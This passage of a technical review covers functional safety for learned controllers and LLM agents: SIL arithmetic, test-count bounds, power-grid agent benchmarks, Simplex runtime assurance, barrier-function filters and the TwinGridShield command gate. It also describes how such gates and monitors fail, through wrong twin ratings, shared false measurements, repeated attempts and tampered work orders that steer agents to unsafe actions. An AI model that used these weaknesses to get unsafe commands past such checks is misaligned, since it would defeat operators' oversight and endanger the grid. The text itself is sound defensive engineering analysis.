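The result holds only if each test finds every hidden failure. If the yearly test finds only 90 per cent of them and the rest remain until an overhaul every ten years, the undiscovered tenth has ten times as long to accumulate. It therefore adds as much to the average as all the failures did in the first calculation. The total becomes about 0.0083, or one overflow in 12,000 years. The trip is still within the SIL 2 band but no longer meets the company's target.

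The company could install a second complete trip, so that either one can stop the flow. If the two failed independently, the average probability that both were broken at the same time would be about 0.000026, some 170 times lower than for a single trip. But identical devices in the same place are prone to failing together from a common cause. Engineers often represent these common-cause failures as a fixed share of all failures.

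With a common share of 10 per cent, the calculation has two parts:

- The common failures act like a single trip with a tenth of the original failure rate. They contribute 0.1 × 0.0044, or about 0.00044.
- The remaining 90 per cent have to strike both channels within the same test interval. They contribute (0.9 × 0.0088)² ÷ 3, or about 0.00002. The division by three comes from averaging over the year a probability that grows with the square of time.

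The total is about 0.00046, of which roughly 95 per cent comes from common failures. Doubling the equipment has improved the trip by a factor of less than ten. A third identical channel would reduce only the remaining 5 per cent, so the money would be better spent on a sensor that works on a different principle or on a separate cable route.

The common share therefore largely determines the answer, but it is also the number with the least direct evidence, because plants seldom have enough double failures to measure it. The IEC 61508 series includes a method for estimating it, but that method covers hardware-related causes and gives no figure for two channels that run the same learned model. When such a model gets an unusual situation wrong, both copies will make the same mistake, so duplication gives no protection against it.

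### What a clean test record proves

Failure rates of this kind come from records pooled across many devices. A new design may have no such records, so its developer might want to rely on tests alone. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, it will pass all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. For more than a few dozen trials, this bound is very close to 3/n.

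After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the safeguard fails on no more than 1 per cent of demands. Supporting the single trip's failure probability of 0.0044 at the same confidence would take about 680 trials without a failure, and the duplicated trip would need about 6,500. Few plants could run that many, so engineers calculate the probability from the parts and use tests of the complete system mainly to catch mistakes in design and installation.

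The trials must also be independent and representative. Repeating the same tank-filling test 300 times in mild weather gives little evidence of how the safeguard will perform on a winter night with a partly blocked sensor. If real demands differ from the trials in ways that affect whether the safeguard works, the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them, however large n is.

A failure rate estimated from random inputs does not hold when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose a detector of false gauge readings misses one pattern in 100,000. It will probably pass 30,000 random trials without an error, which correctly bounds its failure rate on random inputs at one in 10,000. But an intruder who discovers the missed pattern will use it every time, and the detector will fail on nearly every attack. More random trials give little protection, because they are unlikely to include that pattern.

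The failure-on-demand calculation has the same gap, because its failure rate and common share both describe chance events. Tests by skilled attackers provide a different kind of useful evidence. They show what particular people achieved with a given amount of time, access and knowledge. Each attempt builds on the one before, so a count of failed attempts cannot be used in the 3/n formula.

### How grids, aircraft and road vehicles compare

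The grid's protective relays act far more often than a typical process trip because lightning, wind and trees often cause faults, so companies can learn from real demands as well as tests. The rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) set maximum intervals between relay tests, typically six years, or twelve for digital relays that monitor themselves and report faults. Owners must also review the times when protection opened a circuit breaker and identify misoperations, which include failing to trip, tripping too slowly and tripping without need. For each misoperation, they must find the cause and plan a correction.

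Field records cover only the conditions that have occurred. A relay with a wrong setting can have a perfect record for years if no event reaches that setting. This may have happened with the mismatched generator settings in Spain.

Aircraft software rarely gets a numerical failure probability. Certification rules require that a failure condition that could cause a catastrophe be extremely improbable, which regulators commonly read as less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through flight alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. The main software guidance, DO-178C, instead calls for evidence about how engineers built and checked the code. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition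 in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

This is strong evidence that the software does what its requirements say, but the requirements can be wrong. MCAS would have followed its single faulty sensor even if its code had been flawless.

Developers of automated vehicles cannot list every requirement, because nobody can describe every traffic situation in advance. Distance driven is also weak evidence unless the distance is very large. To show a rate below one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, and a major software change in the meantime would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles are evidence for the new version. Developers therefore build catalogues of scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a child stepping out from behind a van, and vary the speeds, distances and weather. They run most of these in simulation and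 a smaller number on test tracks.

Testing from a catalogue of scenarios focuses on dangerous moments that ordinary driving seldom produces, but it can miss hazards that the catalogue omits. A test programme that shared Uber's assumption about crosswalks would not have revealed the problem. Some methods sample scenarios at random or favour the riskiest combinations, but they too can vary only what the developers chose to model.

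### Why learned components break these methods

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on using AI in and around safety functions. India has since adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report traces most of the difficulty to how developers build a learned model. They select data and a measure of success, and training produces the behaviour, so they do not write down what the model should do in each situation.

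A factory test compares a device with its specification, but a learned model has no complete specification. On the tank, engineers could train a model to recognise a faulty gauge from thousands of examples and test it on others, but they would have no written requirement for how it should treat a gauge that sticks only in frost. According to the technical report, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." The model may also learn imperfectly from cases that are in the data.

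Measuring how much of the code the tests run also loses most of its value for neural networks. Ordinary software follows different branches in different situations, so tests that reach every branch exercise every rule. A typical neural network performs the same sequence of multiplications for every input, so one test can run all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will respond to the next input.

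Engineers also cannot easily verify one protection at a time in a trained model. In conventional software, they can usually link a hazard to a specific piece of logic and test that logic separately. If they add frost examples to the gauge detector's training data, that may also change how it responds to a leaking pipe, so they have to retest every hazard the model is supposed to handle.

Engineers call it drift when conditions change after a model goes into service. The technical report gives the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to judge how close a worker may come to a machine. If the plant later runs the machine faster, the safe distance grows, but the sensor readings look the same, so the model keeps applying the old limit. Tests done at the slower speed no longer represent the conditions the model will face.

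Retraining may correct the drift, but it produces a different model. Under the rules for conventional safety systems, retraining counts as a modification, so engineers have to assess and validate it. The earlier failure-free trials tested the old model, so the count for the 3/n rule restarts at zero unless someone can show that the change could not affect their results. A company that retrains every month has only a month to gather field evidence on each version.

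### What the AI standards propose

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how closely the AI is involved in a safety function and by how well engineers can show that the technology has the properties that safety requires.

The involvement scale runs from A to D. At level A, the AI operates within the safety system, either making decisions (A1) or only supporting them, for example through diagnostics (A2). At level B, engineers use AI only while developing the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, separation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function.

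The technology scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods where those standards fall short. For Class III, no known set of methods can show a sufficient reduction in risk. The technical report expects deep learning models to fall into Class II or III, although the program libraries that run them may be Class I. Under these definitions, a large language model would probably be in Class III at present.

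The technical report contains no suitable requirements for Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, existing standards apply to every class because the AI cannot interfere with the safety function. The classification table also restricts levels A to C to models trained in advance, and allows a model to keep learning while in use only at level D.

An AI controller with a separate conventional trip will usually belong in Level C. The controller cannot disable the trip, but it can change how often the trip has to act. Suppose a learned controller on the tank fails dangerously once a year, compared with once in ten years for the controller it replaced. The single trip is as reliable as before, but the tank would now overflow about once in 2,300 years. To meet the original target, the company would need a trip ten times better, which is SIL 3. The duplicated trip, at 0.00046, would just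 be sufficient. An operator who replaces a controller therefore has to recalculate the requirements for the trip, even if the trip itself has not changed.

For Class II models, the technical report ties the test data to the hazard analysis. Developers should check four things:

- The data include every safety-relevant scenario that the analysis identified.
- Within each scenario, the test data cover the reasonable variations.
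- There are enough examples of each variation, and they are diverse enough.
- The results stay stable when an input changes in a way that should not matter.

For the gauge detector, the first check might require examples of stuck, drifting and disconnected gauges. The second would vary the filling rate and temperature for each fault. This is a sensible way to find omissions, but it depends on the hazard analysis being complete, because a fault that nobody thought of will be missing from both the analysis and the data.

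The technical report is more limited on deliberate manipulation. It describes how small, carefully chosen changes to an input, including changes made with physical stickers, can produce a very different output, and it surveys defences and cases where they failed. It advises developers to consider who could attack and through which sensors. But it focuses on whether the system stays safe during such an attack, and leaves controlling the attack itself to security standards.

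ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information and does not set requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to BSI, the British standards body, the reason for the project is that existing general standards do not fully address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The road vehicle industry has moved faster with its own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, which drew on TR 5469.

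According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, the first part of the new series covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing or verifying safety functions. The BSI text adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

The series was still incomplete in spring 2026. According to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the third part, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April. A committee draft can still change considerably. The British catalogue still lists the original technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current.

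### Simulators and hardware in the loop

Much of the testing these standards call for has to happen in simulation, because a company cannot overfill a real tank hundreds of times or black out a city to see how a controller responds. In a simulator, engineers can combine faults that would be too dangerous to create on site, and they know the simulated system's exact state at every moment.

Developers usually make their tests more realistic in steps. They first test a mathematical model of the controller, then its actual software, and then the physical device in a hardware-in-the-loop test. When the device is a relay, a fast computer simulates the grid and sends the relay the voltages and currents it would measure during a fault. The relay sends its trip signal back to the computer, which opens a simulated breaker and calculates what happens next. This can reveal delays and interface errors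 that do not appear when everything runs inside one program.

Each method leaves something out. A software simulation contains only the physics and equipment faults that its developers included. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real electronics but still simulates the grid and usually leaves out the site's wiring and staff. A test on the real plant includes all of these, but staff can try only a few conditions and must avoid the most dangerous ones. TR 5469 therefore recommends running the same scenarios at several levels and using physical tests to check the simulator's predictions.

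Testers also need evidence that the simulator itself is adequate. The technical report's criteria are whether it suits the purpose, can reveal the faults of interest, has correct code and reproduces real measurements closely enough. These checks are especially important for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. If developers train and test it in the same simulator, an error in the simulated physics will affect the controller's behaviour, and the test will not reveal the problem. The error is a common cause, like a bad calibration shared by two sensors.

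Published research on AI in power systems often falls well short of this. Xie finds that many studies score models by accuracy or cost without working out how the models' errors would affect voltage, frequency or protection. The simulations also tend to underrepresent changes in the network's layout, communication delays, failed sensors, manipulation and rare combinations of faults. Several of these conditions contributed to the accidents and attacks described earlier.

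### Benchmarks for AI agents

Because an LLM agent can choose its own sequence of steps, tests must also examine how it uses its tools. Three preprints from June 2026 offer benchmarks for this in power engineering. The benchmarks measure whether agents can do engineering work, which is necessary for safe use but not sufficient.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) is the broadest test, with 41 types of task, from calculating fault currents and setting relays to restoring supply after an outage. The agent submits numbers or decisions in a fixed format, and a program recalculates the physics to check them. A solution that violates a hard constraint, such as a generator's limit, scores zero. The agent's written explanation does not count towards the score, because it can be fluent even when the setting would fail in practice.

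The three agents in the main test met all the hard constraints on 39 or 40 of the 41 public tasks, and on 40 or 41 of the 41 tasks in a second set with freshly generated numbers. One agent had a perfect score on the second set, but by the 3/n rule the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 7 per cent. That bound applies only to small, self-contained problems like these, and each agent attempted each task once.

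Four other models, which a company might choose for cost or privacy, did less well. Their average scores on the public tasks ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 in one agent program and from 0.44 to 0.85 in another. Changing the program alone lowered one model's score by 0.34 points. A company therefore cannot assume that a model's score will hold in a product that runs the same model with different software. The mistakes included battery schedules that broke the charge limits and a fault current a thousand times too small, which would produce a badly wrong relay setting if an engineer used it.

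Trashchenkov also found an error in the benchmark. In one task, all three agents correctly identified the same section of a power line as damaged, but the scoring program marked them wrong because it modelled the fault indicators along the line incorrectly. The program's self-check had passed because the reference solution used the same faulty function. This is a small, well-documented example of two checks agreeing because they share a mistake. Trashchenkov now treats any task that all agents fail in the same way as a possible benchmark error and inspects it. The method worked here because the agents were strong. On harder tasks, where genuine failures are common, a shared failure will be weaker evidence of a benchmark error.

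The scoring programs use simplified calculations instead of a full power-system simulator. The agents also do not have to operate professional engineering software, which is a large part of the real job.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) puts more weight on how the agent works. The agent gets a grid model, a set of tools and a limited number of validation calculations, and a hidden program checks its final report. In the pilot study, agents searched a 39-node network for the pairs of outages that would overload lines most severely. A grid with 46 lines and transformers has 1,035 possible pairs, so an agent with limited calculations has to choose which to examine. The benchmark recorded whether agents found the worst pairs, and also whether they repeated calculations, supported their findings with evidence and submitted a report.

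The pilot used DC power flow, a simplified calculation that estimates how power divides among lines but ignores voltage. It could therefore show the kind of overload that spread through Ohio in 2003, but not a voltage collapse like the one in Spain.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, covers how a grid behaves just after a disturbance. It starts with two tasks, and in one of them agents look for faults in the models that grid operators use for such studies. It runs each agent repeatedly and reports success rates, which suits systems that may answer differently each time. Two tasks provide only limited evidence, and both are engineering studies, in which a person has time to check the result before anyone acts on it.

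Public test beds may eventually cover more realistic conditions. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced Mjölnir, a platform where utilities and suppliers can upload their own models for adversarial tests. Mjölnir estimates how likely a model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data under attack. It is the only one of these tools that focuses mainly on deliberate manipulation.

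Three months later, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced an extension called Stormbreaker, for language models and agents in OT. Users can change one element at a time, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. This addresses the problem in Trashchenkov's results, where the same model scored very differently in different software. Users can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails, which gives operators an estimate of the model's limit that a pass mark would not. Neither announcement reports any test results, so it is unclear how closely the environments resemble a working plant or how current agents perform in them.

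*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a preprint, observes that PowerAgentBench varies the operating conditions but never corrupts the evidence the agent relies on. The preprint also finds no earlier work that corrupts the evidence shared by an agent and the gate that checks it, not even NRT-Bench, where attackers manipulate teams of LLM operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Trashchenkov's benchmark does include a task on finding bad measurements, but an agent told to look for bad data has a much easier job than one with no reason to doubt its readings.

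## Can a simple check contain a controller that cannot be verified?

When engineers cannot show that a learned controller is safe, they can try to limit the harm from its mistakes by putting a small, well-understood check between it and the equipment. In runtime assurance, this check monitors the untrusted controller while it runs and switches control to a trusted fallback when the system nears the limits of safe operation.

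Some fighter jets already have a simple check that can override the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. The jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run time assurance. The recovery did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying, so the same approach could in principle protect against a faulty neural network.

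### Verify the fallback, not the controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a company has a slow sorting program that it has proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. It runs the fast one first. A small verified routine lets that program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct no matter what the fast program does.

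Control is harder to check than sorting because nobody can tell from a single valve command whether it is the best one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the command. If so, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the fallback takes over. Engineers therefore have to verify the fallback and the decision module that switches to it, but not the advanced controller.

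The fallback can be much less capable than the controller it replaces, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. On the petrol tank, it might only close the inlet valve. Sha's industrial example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the main controller is in use, the aircraft is supposed to stay within conditions the simpler one can handle.

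This arrangement eases the retraining problem because the check does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers do not have to verify the check again after each update to the controller. But as with the tank's trip, a worse controller needs a more reliable fallback. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself, even with runtime assurance.

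According to Sha, engineers must prove that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults it is supposed to handle. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the software runs on one computer and that computer crashes, the fallback is lost along with the complex controller.

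### When the fallback has to take over

The safe set contains every state in which the system is currently within its limits. The recoverable set contains only the safe states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" to mean only the recoverable states. They give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

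Suppose the tank's limit is 10 metres and the largest possible net inflow raises the level by 0.2 metres a minute. The inlet valve takes two minutes to close, and the flow falls steadily as it does, so the level rises another 0.2 metres after the valve starts to move. At full inflow, a level of 9.7 metres is recoverable because the petrol will stop at 9.9. A level of 9.9 metres is still within the limit but is no longer recoverable, since the petrol will reach 10.1.

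The switching condition must hand control to the fallback before the system leaves the recoverable set. If the decision module checks the tank once a minute, the level can rise 0.2 metres between checks, so the fallback must take over at 9.6 metres instead of 9.8. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes it as common to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks.

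Any further delay requires more room. If a command takes two minutes to reach the valve, the level rises another 0.4 metres at the old rate, so the switch has to happen at 9.2 metres. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) makes the same point mathematically. A check cannot change commands already on their way, so it can guarantee safety only if the system will stay safe until the first new command takes effect. In the Spanish blackout, a fallback that needed a minute to act would have had to start before the first major loss of generation.

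For a simple tank, engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance. For a large system this may be impossible, so the check instead simulates the fallback from the state that the proposed command would produce. If the simulated system stays within its limits and ends in a condition known to be safe, the check allows the command. Hobbs and colleagues note that these forecasts become more sensitive to noise and model errors the further ahead they extend.

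The simulation can also replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the fallback may itself be a neural network, because the system checks the fallback's plans as they arrive. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands. The proof of safety then depends on the model that the check uses to predict where the aircraft will go.

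Designers must also decide when to hand control back. If the advanced controller takes over again as soon as the danger has passed, it may immediately cause the same danger, and control will switch rapidly between the two controllers. Engineers call this chattering, and it can wear out valves and motors. Auto GCAS avoids it by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to reset them.

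### Blocking, adjusting or predicting

A check can respond to a dangerous command in several ways. A shield blocks the command and substitutes a safe action. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible to make it safe. A gate predicts the command's result, then approves or rejects it. Engineers use these names loosely, and one product may combine all three.

The choice between a filter and a gate depends partly on the equipment. A filter suits quantities that vary continuously, such as a valve's position, but is of little use for a circuit breaker, which is either open or closed. Gates suit LLM agents, which typically issue separate commands with enough time between them for a calculation.

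Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from its limit. On the tank, this can be the remaining height:

h = 10 − level

As long as h is zero or more, the tank has not overflowed. The filter enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the remaining height changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition allows the level to approach the limit, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

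Suppose the level is 9 metres and α is 0.1 per minute. Then h, the remaining height, is 1 metre, and the level may rise by no more than 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 metres a minute. If the controller's command would raise the level by 0.2 metres a minute, the filter cuts the rise to 0.1. It leaves a rise of 0.05 unchanged. At 9.5 metres the permitted rise is 0.05 metres a minute, and at 9.9 metres it is 0.01.

Even if the controller always requests the maximum, the remaining height decays exponentially. From 1 metre it falls to about 0.37 metres after ten minutes and 0.05 after half an hour, but it never reaches zero. A digital filter works in steps, so it needs a slightly different rule. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves that if each step preserves at least a fixed fraction of h, h cannot become negative. With a fraction of 0.9 and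 one step a minute, the remaining height could fall from 1 metre to 0.9 and then to 0.81.

A larger α gives the controller more freedom, but the equipment limits how large it can be. With α at 2 per minute, the filter would permit the full rise of 0.2 metres a minute until the level reached 9.9 metres. The valve needs 0.2 metres to stop the flow, so it could not close fast enough to satisfy the equation, and the tank would overflow. For this valve, α can be at most 0.5 per minute, which makes the filter start acting at 9.6 metres.

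The filter also has to allow for disturbances it does not control. If a customer could suddenly stop drawing petrol and add 0.05 metres a minute to the rise, the filter at 9 metres should let the controller raise the level by only 0.05 metres a minute instead of 0.1. The designer has to choose the size of this allowance. The guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds it, but an allowance larger than necessary slows the filling of the tank.

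### How filters perform in tests

Two preprints from 2026 suggest that the type of filter matters a great deal on machines that are hard to control. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a four-legged robot while a trained adversary pushed its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. The robot counted as safe if no corner of its torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. It stayed safe in 16 per cent of runs with no filter, in 38 per cent with a filter that switched to a fallback at the last moment, and in all 50 runs with a filter that adjusted commands smoothly.

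Oh and colleagues attribute the switching filter's poor result to small errors in its learned estimate of the danger, which matter most when the filter waits until the last moment to act. The filter also chattered so much that the robot made little progress. Every filter they tested kept all runs safe on an inverted pendulum, a much simpler machine. The advantage of smooth filtering may therefore be smaller for a slow process with an accurate model, such as the tank.

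Fifty safe runs are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent by the 3/n rule, and that bound applies only to the simulator and adversary tested. The theory guarantees safety for an exact barrier function, but for complicated machines developers have to train a neural network to approximate it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not directly apply to the approximation. A learned filter therefore reintroduces part of the problem it was supposed to solve, although developers can test it further after training.

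*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) examines what happens when a disturbance is larger than the designer assumed. In one simulated example, short, strong pushes exceeded the limit built into a conventional robust filter, and the vehicle collided. Raising the assumed limit made collisions rarer, but the filter interfered more. The paper's alternative sets its limit on the total disturbance over time instead of its size at each moment, so it can tolerate brief peaks.

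They also tested delay by having six simulated vehicles swap places while their motors responded later than they had in training. A conventional robust filter did well with moderate delays but got much worse with long ones. The new filter performed best, both in this test and in a physical one in which a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. But So and colleagues say that the filter depends on the quality of its fallback, and that their guarantee also does not automatically cover the learned version.

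### A gate for commands to the grid

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026), a single-author simulation study, applies a gate to commands from LLM agents on a power grid. It starts from the problem that a correctly written command can still be dangerous. For example, a tampered work order might lead an agent to open a heavily loaded line, and the command would look like any other.

The agent has no direct access to the equipment. The gate first checks that each proposal is one of four permitted kinds: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some demand, or doing nothing. It then tries the action on a network twin, a computer model of the grid used to predict what an action will do. The action passes only if the twin shows that the following conditions hold:

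- The network stays connected and the calculation has a solution.
- No line or transformer carries more than its rating.
- Every generator stays within its limits.
- The cuts in demand stay within set budgets, including one for critical customers.

If any condition fails, the gate takes no action on the grid, lists the violated rules and alerts a person or a separate certified controller. It also records every decision in a log where each entry depends on the previous one, so later tampering is detectable. Because the gate examines only the predicted effect, it works the same way whether or not the model's training would have led the model to refuse the request.

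The tests used the IEEE 14-bus model, a small standard test network with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. Rafy ran 1,000 trials, half of them under simulated attack. Instead of a language model, he used a random program set to propose an unsafe action with a probability of 84 per cent under attack and 6 per cent otherwise. In the 500 attacked trials, it made 421 unsafe proposals.

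| Safeguard | Unsafe actions released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None (direct execution) | 421 |
| Check of the command's format | 421 |
| Text filter | 210 |
| TwinGridShield gate | 0 |

Rafy chose the probability that produced the 421, so the figure cannot be read as an attack success rate. The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe proposal was correctly formatted. The text filter's result also depends largely on the mix of simulated attacks. The filter looked for four markers, which appeared in two of the four attack styles, so it blocked about half of the proposals.

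The zero needs the most careful interpretation. Rafy used the gate's own calculation to decide which actions counted as unsafe, with the same twin, grid data, ratings and rules, so the gate could disagree with the answer key only if its code contained a mistake. This makes the zero useful as a software test, because it shows that the program conforms to its own rule and that no proposal bypassed the gate. As Rafy acknowledges, it is not evidence that the rule matches a real grid. The same applies to the finding that the gate never rejected a safe action.

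The gate typically took 0.18 milliseconds to reach a decision, but a real transmission network is far larger, and a fuller calculation would take longer.

### What happens when the twin is wrong

A second experiment is more informative because it gave the gate slightly wrong data. Rafy judged 1,000 more proposals against a grid that differed from the twin, excluding cases where the grid was already unsafe before the action. The table gives the unsafe-approval rate, which is the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate approved.

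| Error in the gate's data | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at each node is wrong by up to this much, in either direction | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Every line's true rating is lower than modelled by this much | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand did less damage than errors in ratings because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the rating errors were all in the same direction. If a line can carry 80 megawatts but the twin rates it at 100, the gate will approve any action that loads it to 90. Such errors can occur without an attacker, because a line's true capacity falls on a hot, still day, and a gate that uses one fixed rating all year will sometimes be wrong.

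Even the lower figures matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each unsafe proposal had an independent 5.63 per cent chance of approval, 20 attempts would give a 69 per cent chance of at least one approval. A skilled attacker would also look for actions that exploit the twin's errors instead of proposing actions at random. An operator should therefore treat a run of rejections as a possible attack and suspend the agent.

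The experiment covers only part of the risk. Rafy set artificial ratings to make the limits matter, so the percentages would differ on another network. The twin used DC power flow, so it could not have predicted a voltage collapse. Each trial involved a single action, so the study does not show whether the gate would catch a series of actions that each look acceptable but are dangerous together.

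Not all gates rely on physical prediction. Some gates for LLM agents check where a value came from and whether the agent may pass it to a particular tool. *ConfGuard* (2026), a gate for agents that plan maintenance, instead checks whether a value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. It claims that the two methods reject entirely separate sets of commands, which is too strong because an impossible value from an untrusted document should fail both. An operator can still reasonably use them together, since checking the source can catch a forged reading that is physically plausible, and checking the physics can catch some mistakes from a trusted source.

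Using a learned model as the twin would add a further weakness. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned predictors, points out that an inaccurate forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Planning software that searches for the best action tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If the agent and the gate share such a model, the agent may settle on the actions that the gate wrongly approves, without anyone intending it.

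### The cost of stepping in unnecessarily

The obvious remedy for an inaccurate twin is a safety margin, such as setting the gate to assume that every line's rating is 20 per cent below nominal. That would compensate for the rating error in Rafy's experiment, but on days when the nominal ratings were correct, the gate would also reject safe actions. The false-rejection rate, which is the share of safe actions that a gate rejects, was zero throughout the experiment. For the rating errors this was inevitable, because overestimating every rating cannot cause a gate to reject a safe action. The study did not measure how much a margin would raise the false-rejection rate.

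Even a low rate of false rejections can cause serious problems. Suppose an agent proposes 200 safe actions a day and the gate wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them. Staff would have to handle two false rejections a day, or about 730 a year. If the agent proposes something dangerous only once a year, staff will soon learn to expect rejections to be mistakes. They may start approving rejected actions by habit or switch the gate off, much as workers elsewhere have bypassed interlocks to keep production moving.

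To address this danger, the designers of Auto GCAS made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third. Hobbs and colleagues say this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection.

To find out which interventions were unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would be too late. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, interrupt a manoeuvre or turn the system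 off.

The F-16's check can wait so late because the aircraft's recovery is quick and predictable. The tank's valve takes two minutes to close, so its check has to act much earlier and will more often act unnecessarily. A faster valve would reduce the risks of acting too late and of acting unnecessarily, while adjusting the threshold reduces one risk only by increasing the other.

The right balance also depends on what an intervention does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the aircraft with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds. Rejecting an agent's proposal to save some fuel similarly does little harm, but rejecting its proposal to relieve an overloaded line could be as harmful as approving a bad one.

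### What has to be true for the check to work

Rafy's gate comes with a short proof that no released action will break its rules. The proof is sound, but it depends on assumptions about the equipment and data that the gate cannot guarantee. Simplex designs and safety filters depend on similar assumptions.

- **No path around the check.** Every command has to pass through it. The intruders in Poland took over controllers through a mobile-data network, and a gate attached to an AI agent would never have received their commands. The same is true if a maintenance laptop or an old remote-access account can still operate the valve.
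- **A correct model.** The recoverable set, the barrier condition and the twin's forecast are all calculations about the equipment. A valve that has become slower with age can invalidate them, even though nobody has changed the software.
- **A working fallback.** It has to be available, act in time and lead somewhere safe. TwinGridShield's immediate response to a rejected command is to do nothing, which is reasonable when the grid is healthy. After a line has failed, doing nothing may allow the next one to overload.
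- **Complete rules.** A check enforces only the limits that its designers wrote down. Rules can also be too rigid. TwinGridShield approves an action only if the grid meets every limit afterwards. If an emergency needs two actions to clear an overload, the gate would reject the first because it does not solve the whole problem alone. Rafy's tests did not cover such a case.
- **True measurements.** The check has to start from the actual state of the system.

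Engineers can test several of these assumptions with familiar methods, such as timing the valve, listing every route to the equipment and running the fallback on a schedule. The main protection against missing rules is the hazard analysis, which may be incomplete.

Measurements are harder to verify, because the check usually relies on the same sensors as the controller. Auto GCAS monitors its supporting systems and does not start a manoeuvre if one of them has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This works only for failures that the monitors recognise. If the tank's gauge reads 9 metres when the level is 9.9, and nothing reports a fault, the filter will permit a rise ten times faster than it should.

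## What if the check itself is given false data?

A second gauge on the petrol tank would expose the false reading if the filter compared the two. Grid operators make similar comparisons across whole networks. This catches most faulty meters, but researchers have known since 2009 that it can miss coordinated false readings. A gate that checks an AI agent may then approve a dangerous action because both rely on the same false measurements.

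### How grid operators check their measurements

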